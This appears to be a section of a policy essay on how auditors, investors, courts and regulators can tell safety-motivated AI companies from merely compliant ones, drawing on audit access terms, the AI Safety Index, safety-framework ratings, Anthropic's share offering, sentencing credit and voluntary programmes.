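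A company can coach employees for an audit most easily when it decides whom the auditor meets. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

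If 200 people worked on a release and 20 of them thought the company had rushed it, an auditor who interviews ten people at random has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If managers choose the ten, the chance may be close to zero, even if nobody lies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore stresses the assessor's right to explain the limits of its work in public, so that readers at least know how much the company controlled.

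Staff may also hold back because of what happened to colleagues. Tomek Korbak, another of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not his dismissal was justified, an engineer deciding how much to tell Apollo will probably think of him. An auditor should therefore ask for written assurance that frank answers will not count as a breach of policy.

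Auditors can be captured without taking money. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant that close to a client would probably have to step aside, but the people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it mostly know each other. METR's November report is evidence against capture, since a friendly auditor could have chosen a softer word than "understates". Goodfire faces a different temptation, because an auditor that might one day sell itself to a company has a reason to please it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

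A truthful auditor can also run out of time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and says the six METR staff at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. A team that small would do better to reconstruct three or four decisions, as the NRC's culture assessors do, than to skim a year of documents.

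Auditors fall back on checklists when they are pressed for time. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and want auditors to set their own criteria and change the scope if they find something unexpected. An auditor working from a checklist might check only whether the safety team approved a release before launch. Brayfield has the signature, so it passes. An auditor with more freedom would ask when the person who signed received the results, and might learn that they arrived eleven minutes before the signature.

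## What investors and the public can see

An investor who reads Brayfield's published safety report learns that the safety team approved the release, but not that the team had received the results only eleven minutes before. Companies write much of the public record themselves, and most of it describes promises and disclosures, which a merely compliant company can easily copy.

### The AI Safety Index

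One of the broadest public ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains.

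Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's 2.28 is listed as a C in the results table but a C+ in the text, so the numbers are more reliable than the letters.

By a rough count, 19 indicators reward conduct or results, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, and 18 reward publishing or signing something, such as the EU's Code of Practice. A few, such as lobbying, could be counted in either group. The last column below is a guess at what Brayfield could score.

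| Domain | Conduct or results | Publication, promises or positions | Best grade | Brayfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 5 | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | 0 | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 4 | B- | B- |
| Existential safety | 3 | 1 | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 | B | C |
| Information sharing | 0 | 10 | B+ | B+ |

In this example, Brayfield publishes whatever the best company publishes and runs the tests that its legally binding framework requires. It has a good whistleblower policy that nobody has used, and it does no research on controlling more advanced AI. Its average is 2.05, slightly above Google DeepMind's. The highest grade any company received was in information sharing, where every indicator concerns communication.

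The institute gave its reviewers a summary of what California, New York, Illinois and the EU require, but let them decide how to use it. A reader interested in motive should ignore any credit for work the law requires.

The more useful evidence in the index comes from cases where a company's record contradicts its documents. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's largely uncooperative approach to regulation. Opposition to a safety law is only moderate evidence of indifference, since a sincere company can think a bill is badly drafted. Opposition to every version of the bill is stronger evidence.

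The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. It also has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. Some reviewers had too little information to judge the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. The institute is also not neutral. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A safety-motivated company might decline because it thinks a prohibition would fail.

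### Grading a company's own words

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria and disregarded everything else the companies had written or done. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest on the "strong risk culture" criterion, at 75%. In its framework, NVIDIA promises "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, along with training and open dialogue. More specifically, it mentions safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. But the passages behind the score contain no dates, numbers or results, so a reader cannot tell whether any of this happens. The same framework scored 10% for encouraging staff to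 speak up, and nothing for audits or board oversight.

xAI scored 50% on risk culture because its framework mentions a staff survey. The survey would ask for employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as benchmark results. It could show how fast staff expect models to improve, but not whether they feel free to object to a release. xAI also put the survey on a list of information that it "may publish", so it promised very little. Some months later, the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

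These two scores barely affect the overall results. Risk culture is a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so NVIDIA's 75% adds only about 0.6 percentage points to its total. The risk is that an investor who wants to know about safety culture looks up that one score and relies on it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They also warn that companies may not do what they promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They accept that ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. They disclose that SaferAI, the research group behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They also print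 the quotations behind every score, so readers can check the NVIDIA and xAI passages.

Brayfield could score very well on such a test by copying other companies' provisions. A framework that combined the best-scoring provisions from all twelve companies would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic's. Companies outside the five leading developers already have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation in the study is that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. Under SB 53, however, a large developer that copied those promises would have to keep them or risk a fine.

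### Anthropic's share offering

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus, which investors can use as evidence. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Anthropic's 318-page preliminary prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times to mean developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pairs this with the company's disclaimer that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly.

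Hiltzik thought these warnings extraordinary, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Either way, the warnings are weak evidence of motive. They protect a company against investors who might later claim it hid a risk, so Brayfield's lawyers would include them too. Anthropic's position on slowing down is more informative because it does not flatter the company. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does, and its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

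Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated social purpose. This gives directors legal protection if they make an expensive safety decision but does not require them to make one. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, but members of the public cannot.

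The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote a special share that gives them no financial stake. NPR says the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees elect three directors directly and nominate a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must approve the nominee. The trust therefore looks weaker than NPR's description suggests, because the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

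The seven founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for a couple of months, the founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees.

The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Public shareholders therefore cannot force them to release a model early or stop them from doing so, and how much protection the structure offers depends on how careful the founders are. The structure also makes their decisions more informative, because a founder who rushes a launch cannot say that shareholders would otherwise have voted him out.

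### What safety is worth to a shareholder

The more an accident would cost shareholders, the more care they should want. Suppose Aldmoor is worth $100 billion and an accident would halve its value. If its extra care cuts the yearly chance of that accident from 2% to 1%, the care saves shareholders an expected $500 million a year. If each three-week delay it causes costs $150 million, shareholders still gain with three delays a year but lose money with four.

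A selfish company with perfect foresight would also accept three delays, so in theory shareholders do not need safety-motivated managers. But managers whose bonuses depend on this year's growth may skip even the first delay. Safety-motivated managers protect investors against such short-sightedness, though they will occasionally accept a delay that costs shareholders more than it saves them.

Investors who own shares in many companies have an extra reason to want AI companies to take precautions. A pension fund with $1 billion in Aldmoor and $99 billion in other companies would lose $1 billion if Aldmoor collapsed. If Aldmoor's model helped someone start a pandemic that cut the value of the other companies by 10%, the fund would lose $9.9 billion more. The fund should therefore want Aldmoor to take precautions that would make no financial sense to someone who owned only Aldmoor's shares.

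Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that safety and profit go together because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, Brayfield has the same reason to build such models. The argument is stronger for failures that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, than for precautions that protect strangers from a pathogen.

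Safety motivation can also lower a company's share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public-benefit status. Any such discount did not prevent a record offering, but nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without that status.

A stock market listing makes delays more expensive for the people who decide on them. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If holding back a model for two months cut its revenue by a tenth over that time, it would lose about $1.1 billion. But investors might conclude that it was falling behind its rivals, and a 5% fall in the share price would cut more than $50 billion from its value of over $1 trillion. Each founder, with a stake of more than $20 billion, would lose over $1 billion on paper. The founders have promised to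 give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their selfish interest in the share price, though they may still want to have more to give.

The listing helps assessors in one way, because if Anthropic now voluntarily delays a model and its shares fall, the delay will be better evidence of motive than it would have been before the listing.

### The critics' statement

Around the time of the offering, about 90 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

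Most of the signatories are outsiders who have read the same news, so their 90 signatures are not 90 separate pieces of evidence. They also have different reasons to object. Some want AI development to stop, while others run AI companies or, like the entrepreneur known online as Beff Jezos, have argued for going faster. This range of views shows that distrust of Anthropic is not confined to one camp, but the statement contains no new facts about the company.

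The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is also doubtful, since Stelling and colleagues note that the company published extensive reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause. The statement's main point, that Anthropic warns of a danger while racing towards it, is harder to answer, because any company can say that the world is safer with it in the lead.

The chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute both signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the index that had ranked Anthropic first. Signing was consistent with that ranking, because a company can be the most careful of nine and still not be careful enough. The ranking is useful to a customer choosing among the nine, but a voter deciding whether to support stricter laws needs to know whether even the best company is safe.

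### Liability for misleading safety claims

Companies' statements are more informative when they can be punished for lying. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the attorney general can seek a fine.

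A false safety claim can cost a company far more under securities law than the $1 million that California can seek for one violation. A company is liable for a materially false statement in its offering documents even if it did not intend to deceive. If Anthropic's prospectus contained a false safety claim, and its discovery caused the shares to fall 10% below the offer price, buyers in the offering could claim about $8 billion. For statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview, investors generally have to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

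Courts treat specific claims more strictly than general ones. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about integrity and compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. When Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq of an "obsession with safety", he probably took little legal risk, and so gave investors little information. Claims about a known danger are riskier. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the plane's crashes. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

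Suppose 80% of safety-motivated companies and 40% of merely compliant ones finished every planned safety test before each release last year, and any company can announce that it did. If lying carries no penalty, every company makes the announcement, and the estimated probability that any one of them is safety-motivated stays at 30%. If liability deters every lie, only the companies that finished their tests make the announcement. The estimate rises to 46% for those companies and falls to about 13% for those that stay silent.

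But liability also discourages true statements. If cautious lawyers persuade half of the companies that finished their tests to say nothing, the estimate for a silent company is 24%, not far below the starting estimate. Outsiders can then no longer tell whether a company is silent because it has something to hide or because its lawyers are cautious. Before the offering, Anthropic declined to answer Hiltzik's questions, citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what companies may say while selling shares. Outsiders got fewer answers as a result, at a time when many of them were deciding whether to invest.

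Companies can also protect themselves by writing vaguely, as xAI did when it changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but think this exposure is part of what makes a framework useful to outsiders.

A regulator or stock exchange could get developers to disclose more by requiring them all to answer the same specific question each year, such as what share of their planned safety tests they finished before each release. A developer could still raise its percentage by planning fewer tests, so it should also have to publish the number it planned.

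## Giving credit for a good safety culture: courts, prosecutors and regulators

A regulator that can recognise a good safety culture will want to reward it, perhaps with fewer inspections or smaller fines, but the reward gives merely compliant companies a reason to imitate it. Suppose 30% of companies are safety-motivated and the rest are merely compliant. Without any reward, 60% of the safety-motivated companies and 10% of the others have an independent staff survey, a whistleblower line and a committee that can delay releases. A company with all three is then 72% likely to be safety-motivated. If the regulator offers leniency worth $20 million a year to every company with these measures, and they cost $2 million a year, Brayfield will set them up within months. If 95% of safety-motivated companies and 90% of the others end up with all three, the probability that a company with them is safety-motivated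 drops to 31%.

The reward could still make the public safer, as long as the regulator keeps checking that Brayfield's whistleblower line works. An engineer can use the line even though Brayfield opened it for the money.

### Culture as a ground of guilt

When a crime requires intent, a court usually convicts a company by finding a senior person who had that intent and attributing it to the company. This rarely works for a large company whose directors knew nothing about the offence. Section 12.3 of Australia's 1995 Criminal Code also lets prosecutors prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes and practices as well as written policies. A court can also consider whether the employee who broke the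 law reasonably expected a senior manager to approve.

If Brayfield's engineers all expected managers to approve an unlawful release, that expectation would count against the company, and a handbook forbidding such releases would be a poor defence. But prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the culture was, and they can often charge the company with an offence that requires no intent.

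Britain gives culture a smaller role. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. Under section 8, jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, and how seriously. They may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged the failure or made people tolerate it. The first conviction, in 2011, was of Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a small firm whose geologist died when an unsupported pit collapsed on him. Most of the companies convicted since have also been small, probably because it is harder to connect directors with a death when the decisions behind it were made several levels below them.

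Under both laws, a court examines culture only after somebody has died or prosecutors have alleged a crime. It never has to certify that a company's culture is good, so a company gains little by faking a good one in advance.

### Credit at sentencing

American courts give credit for good culture. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) traces the practice to the 1980s, when Congress worried that companies were writing off small fines as a cost of doing business. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which sets the guidelines that federal judges use, responded with larger fines for blameworthy companies and reductions for those that policed themselves. It hoped companies would see the reductions as "a powerful financial reason for instituting effective internal compliance programs". Like Bentham, the commissioners wanted to make use of self-interest, and they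 were not trying to find out which companies were sincere.

A judge starts with a culpability score of five points and subtracts three if the company had an effective compliance programme. If the base fine is $10 million, the guidelines recommend a fine of $10 million to $20 million for a score of five, and $4 million to $8 million for a score of two. Since 2004 a programme has counted as effective only if the company also promotes "an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct" and a commitment to obeying the law.

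Hardly any company has earned this credit. Of the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, only 11 got the reduction. Almost 90% had no compliance programme, and courts judged only about one in fifty of the roughly 500 existing programmes good enough.

This low figure does not prove that the other programmes were shams. A judge sees a programme only after it has failed to prevent a crime, and a company usually loses the credit if senior people took part. Prosecutors may also decline to charge the companies that have the best programmes, so a judge never sees those programmes.

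The Commission suggests that the lack of a programme may contribute to prosecutions. But 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small businesses rarely have formal programmes whether or not they break the law. A comparison with similar businesses that were not prosecuted would be more convincing.

Since 2000, courts have also ordered a fifth of convicted organisations to set up a compliance programme. So an outsider who knows only that a company has a programme can't tell whether its managers cared about the law, feared a fine or were following a court order.

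### What prosecutors ask

Companies have more to gain from prosecutors, who can decide not to charge them. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for almost all corporate crime. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), prosecutors will drop a case if the company reported its own misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as a repeat offence within five years. Putting things right includes having an effective compliance programme and disciplining the people responsible. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can still get 50% to 75% off the lowest fine in the guidelines.

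A company gets credit for a disclosure only if it had no existing duty to report and came forward before the Justice Department knew. This rule is sensible for judging motive because it reserves credit for disclosures the company could have avoided making. But as states require AI companies to report more incidents, fewer of their disclosures will qualify. A company can also lose credit by telling the wrong agency. Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026) warns that a company that reports an export violation only to the civil export-control agencies gets no credit in its criminal case.

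Prosecutors use a document called *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to judge compliance programmes. According to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, the document helps them decide whether to bring charges and how to settle a case, and could also matter in civil investigations. Prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.

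The more detailed questions are harder to answer with a policy document. Prosecutors ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, and what it did with the results of measuring its own culture. They also compare the technology and money a company gives its compliance staff with what it puts into pursuing business. At an AI company, these would be much like an auditor's questions about delays and computing power.

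Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* describes an earlier revision that added AI risks to the document. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". The department uses that term for advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026), so the guidance covers a bank that uses an AI agent as well as the company that trained it. But guidance cannot create new crimes, so prosecutors will examine an AI company's safety culture only when they suspect an existing crime such as fraud or hacking.

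Because prosecutors publish their questions, companies can prepare the answers. Brayfield could cancel one unimportant release a year so that it always had an example to give. A prosecutor who suspected this could ask how much revenue each cancelled release would have earned, and whether the safety team had objected to any release that went ahead.

### Cosmetic compliance

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made the best-known case against this kind of credit in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She argued that courts can't easily tell an effective programme from one that is only for show, so a selfish company will buy the cheapest programme that satisfies a court. This harms the public because lower penalties deter less crime and companies waste money on codes and training that prevent little. Krawiec found scant evidence that such programmes reduced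 misconduct. She also pointed out that the lawyers and consultants who advise on these programmes profit when the law requires more compliance work.

The main reply comes from an argument another legal scholar, Jennifer Arlen, made in 1994. If a company has to pay for every crime its employees commit, looking for those crimes can increase the fines it can expect. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an employee committing a crime that carries a $100 million fine, and prosecutors learn of 20% of such crimes. The expected fine is $2 million a year. A serious monitoring programme cuts the chance of a crime to 8%, but the company finds and reports 60% of them. Without any credit, its expected fine rises to $4.8 million.

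The table shows the expected yearly fine under three rules, assuming that prosecutors learn of no other crimes at the company with the serious programme and that a programme for show neither prevents nor detects anything.

| Rule | No programme | Programme for show | Serious programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.8 million |
| 75% off for having a programme | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
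| 75% off for finding and reporting the crime | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |

Krawiec is right about the middle row, where a sham programme is the cheapest choice. But abolishing credit leads to the top row, where a selfish company would rather not look for problems. A selfish company saves on fines by running a serious programme only under the rule in the bottom row, and the $800,000 a year it saves would have to cover the programme's cost. The Justice Department's 2026 policy is close to that rule, since a company must report its own misconduct to get the best outcome.

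AI regulators could follow the same principle by giving credit for dangers that a company found and reported, but not for having a safety committee. This would reward useful behaviour but wouldn't reveal motive, since Brayfield would also report dangers if the discount were large enough.

### Three programmes for exemplary companies

Regulators and trade associations have also tried to reward good companies before anything goes wrong. Researchers have studied whether members of three large American programmes were safer than other companies.

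| Programme | What members got | How they got in |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, run by the chemical industry since 1989 | A better public image | By belonging to the trade association; each company assessed itself |
| Voluntary Protection Programs, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) since 1982 | A flag and no routine inspections | Injury rates better than a recent industry average, a safety management system and a site visit of about four days |
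| Performance Track, run by the EPA from 2000 to 2009 | A flag, fewer routine inspections and less paperwork | An environmental management system, a clean legal record, contact with the local community and, usually, four promises to go beyond the law; no visit before admission |

The chemical industry created the Responsible Care program after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for missing its targets.

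*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxicity-weighted emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with those of other chemical companies. The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their line of business. From 1990 to 1996, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but members did not improve faster in either analysis.

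King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen". Before it existed, companies responded to public pressure in their own ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Afterwards they all displayed the same commitments. They may have joined partly as insurance, since a member that had an accident could say it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox also allow that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

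Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered criticism of the programme by pointing to a new management system and a security programme that outsiders verified. King later reported better results in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, including that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Outside checks may explain the improvement, though these studies don't isolate their effect.

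The EPA's Performance Track programme admitted 783 facilities in all. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, accounted for 142 of the 547 that remained at the end. The EPA described members as top environmental performers, but it had no way to verify this because it collected data on achievements only from facilities that applied. In 2007 its inspector general compared a random sample of members with their industries. Of 27 members, 22 released less toxic material than the average facility in their industry, and 22 of 35 had a better compliance record.

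These figures are less impressive than they look, because a few very dirty plants can pull the average up. If nine plants release one ton each and the tenth releases 91 tons, the average is ten tons and nine of the ten plants beat it. Beating the average is therefore a low standard, and more than a third of the sampled members failed to meet it on compliance.

In a later paper, *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, Coglianese and Nash examined who joined. They matched five members with five similar facilities that had never applied, and interviewed the environmental managers at all ten. They found no significant difference in environmental performance between the two groups. But managers at the member facilities had bosses who liked voluntary programmes, and talked about membership as advertising. Managers at the other plants cared about avoiding accidents and fines, and saw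 little point in impressing outsiders.

A survey with 678 responses had similar results. Applicants rated the importance of government recognition at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for facilities that had not applied. Three-quarters of applicants belonged to some other voluntary programme, compared with less than a third of non-applicants. Coglianese and Nash call the members "organisational extroverts". Both groups rated exemption from inspections almost identically, so the prospect of leniency does not seem to have distinguished applicants from the rest.

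An AI company that publishes long reports, sends scientists to hearings and invites assessors in may care more about safety than its rivals, or it may just like publicity. Its openness is useful either way, because outsiders can check more of what it does.

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs had about 2,200 member sites in 2015. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel cites them as a success because members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But a workplace generally can't join unless its injury rates are already low, so the figure is weak evidence that membership prevents injuries. OSHA commissioned a study of the programmes' effect, but the Government Accountability Office judged the study "not reliable or valid".

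OSHA was also slow to remove members whose safety got worse. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that 12% of the sites it reviewed had an injury or illness rate above their industry's average. It counted 32 deaths at member sites between 2003 and 2008. OSHA had let 17 of the sites where these deaths occurred remain members, including one that had three separate fatal accidents. In 33 years OSHA terminated the membership of 31 sites and asked another 13 to leave because of high injury rates. For part of that time its national office set regional targets for new members, which gave officials a reason to overlook problems.

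Coglianese and Nash argue that such programmes will always be small. An agency that offers a large reward fears embarrassment if a member performs badly, so it makes entry harder and fewer companies apply. Performance Track attracted less than 0.1% of the facilities with environmental permits. Small size would matter less for frontier AI, where five members could make up most of the industry. But a regulator would find it very awkward to expel one of only five members, especially after officials had praised that company in public.

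### Beginning with cooperation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advise regulators to begin with persuasion and become tougher only when a company fails to respond, which avoids having to judge companies in advance. They picture the possible responses as a pyramid. At the wide base, an inspector explains the problem and asks the company to fix it. If the company doesn't fix it, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

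Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing everyone would offend companies that would have complied willingly, and that selfish companies would exploit a regulator who only used persuasion. Their regulator can start by treating Aldmoor and Brayfield alike. Aldmoor fixes the problem because it agrees there is one, and Brayfield fixes it to avoid the harsher penalties further up the pyramid.

Suppose that 30 of 100 companies are safety-motivated and the rest merely comply, and that after a polite letter from the regulator, 95% of the first group and 60% of the second fix a fault within a month. About 30 companies do not, and on average 28 of them are merely compliant. If the regulator then takes tougher measures against the companies that didn't fix the fault, those measures fall mostly on the companies that need them, even though the regulator hasn't tried to work out any company's motive.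 A company that does fix the fault is still only 40% likely to be safety-motivated, so the regulator should keep checking it.

The harshest sanction has to be a credible threat. The American nuclear industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox contrast it with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme because the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when persuasion failed. It had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one of those cases ordered a shutdown. AI regulators have weaker sanctions. California can impose modest fines but cannot revoke a developer's licence, because developers don't need one.

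A selfish company can also exploit lenient treatment of first violations. If inspectors come every four years and a first violation brings only a letter, Brayfield can skip a $600,000 yearly precaution and save up to $2.4 million before anyone objects. The regulator can limit this by making the company repay what it saved, even for a first violation.

A more serious objection is that gradual escalation is unsuitable where a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, because the damage may come before the regulator reaches the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid. Neil Gunningham, one of the pulp-mill researchers, and Peter Grabosky made this argument in *Smart Regulation* (1998). An AI regulator could reasonably start with a letter when a company files an incomplete report, but it should start near the top if the company has released a model without testing whether it helps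 people make pathogens.

### Good faith in the Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must give the European AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. Measure 7.7 lets them deliver it up to 15 business days late, but only if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report immediately.

Samwald and colleagues require the interim report to explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The fuller account of safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators can come later, so a company can sell a model for three weeks before the Office sees the evidence for its conclusion. Aldmoor spent three weeks before its release checking whether its conclusion was right.

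The clause does not define good faith. When the Code came out in 2025, the European Commission said that in the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Much as responsive regulation would suggest, companies needed only to sign to be trusted, but a signature can't be used to tell one signatory from another.

How much evidence the Office needs depends on the stakes. Suppose that holding a launch until the paperwork is complete costs a company $150 million, and that waiting three weeks for a merely compliant company's full report does an expected $50 million of harm. Under the worked model's threshold formula, the Office should allow the delay if the company is more than 25% likely to be safety-motivated. A company it knows nothing about is above that threshold, at 30%. If the expected harm were $450 million instead,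 the threshold would be 75%, and the Office would need much better evidence.

The best evidence would come from the company's earlier delays. The Office could compare each interim report with the full report that followed, and look for bad news that the company already had when it wrote the interim report. It could also ask why the report was late. An outside evaluator's illness is a better reason than a launch date that managers brought forward.

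### Tax credits, medals and safe harbours

Arbel wants governments to rely more on rewards. In April 2026, he argued that there was little support in Washington for mandates, so supporters of AI safety should propose measures that cost companies nothing. His proposals include tax credits for safety research, a tax reduction for customers who buy certified AI systems, priority in government purchasing and a presidential medal. He calls this catalytic regulation because he hopes the rewards will strengthen the people inside AI companies who already care about safety.

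Arbel's best argument concerns how companies divide their resources. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave it only 1% to 2%. The company did not lack money, so a subsidy might work by changing which project a research director chooses next. Arbel compares this with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used tax credits to encourage rich pharmaceutical companies to work on rare diseases.

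Arbel accepts that companies might pass off ordinary AI development as safety research, and he and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose audits to catch this. He also thinks it would be irrational for a company to build elaborate schemes around a modest subsidy. But Brayfield wouldn't need an elaborate scheme if it already spends $500 million a year making its products more reliable. It could call this work safety research and collect $100 million from a 20% credit without changing anything. A credit only for spending above the company's previous level would make relabelling old projects less profitable.

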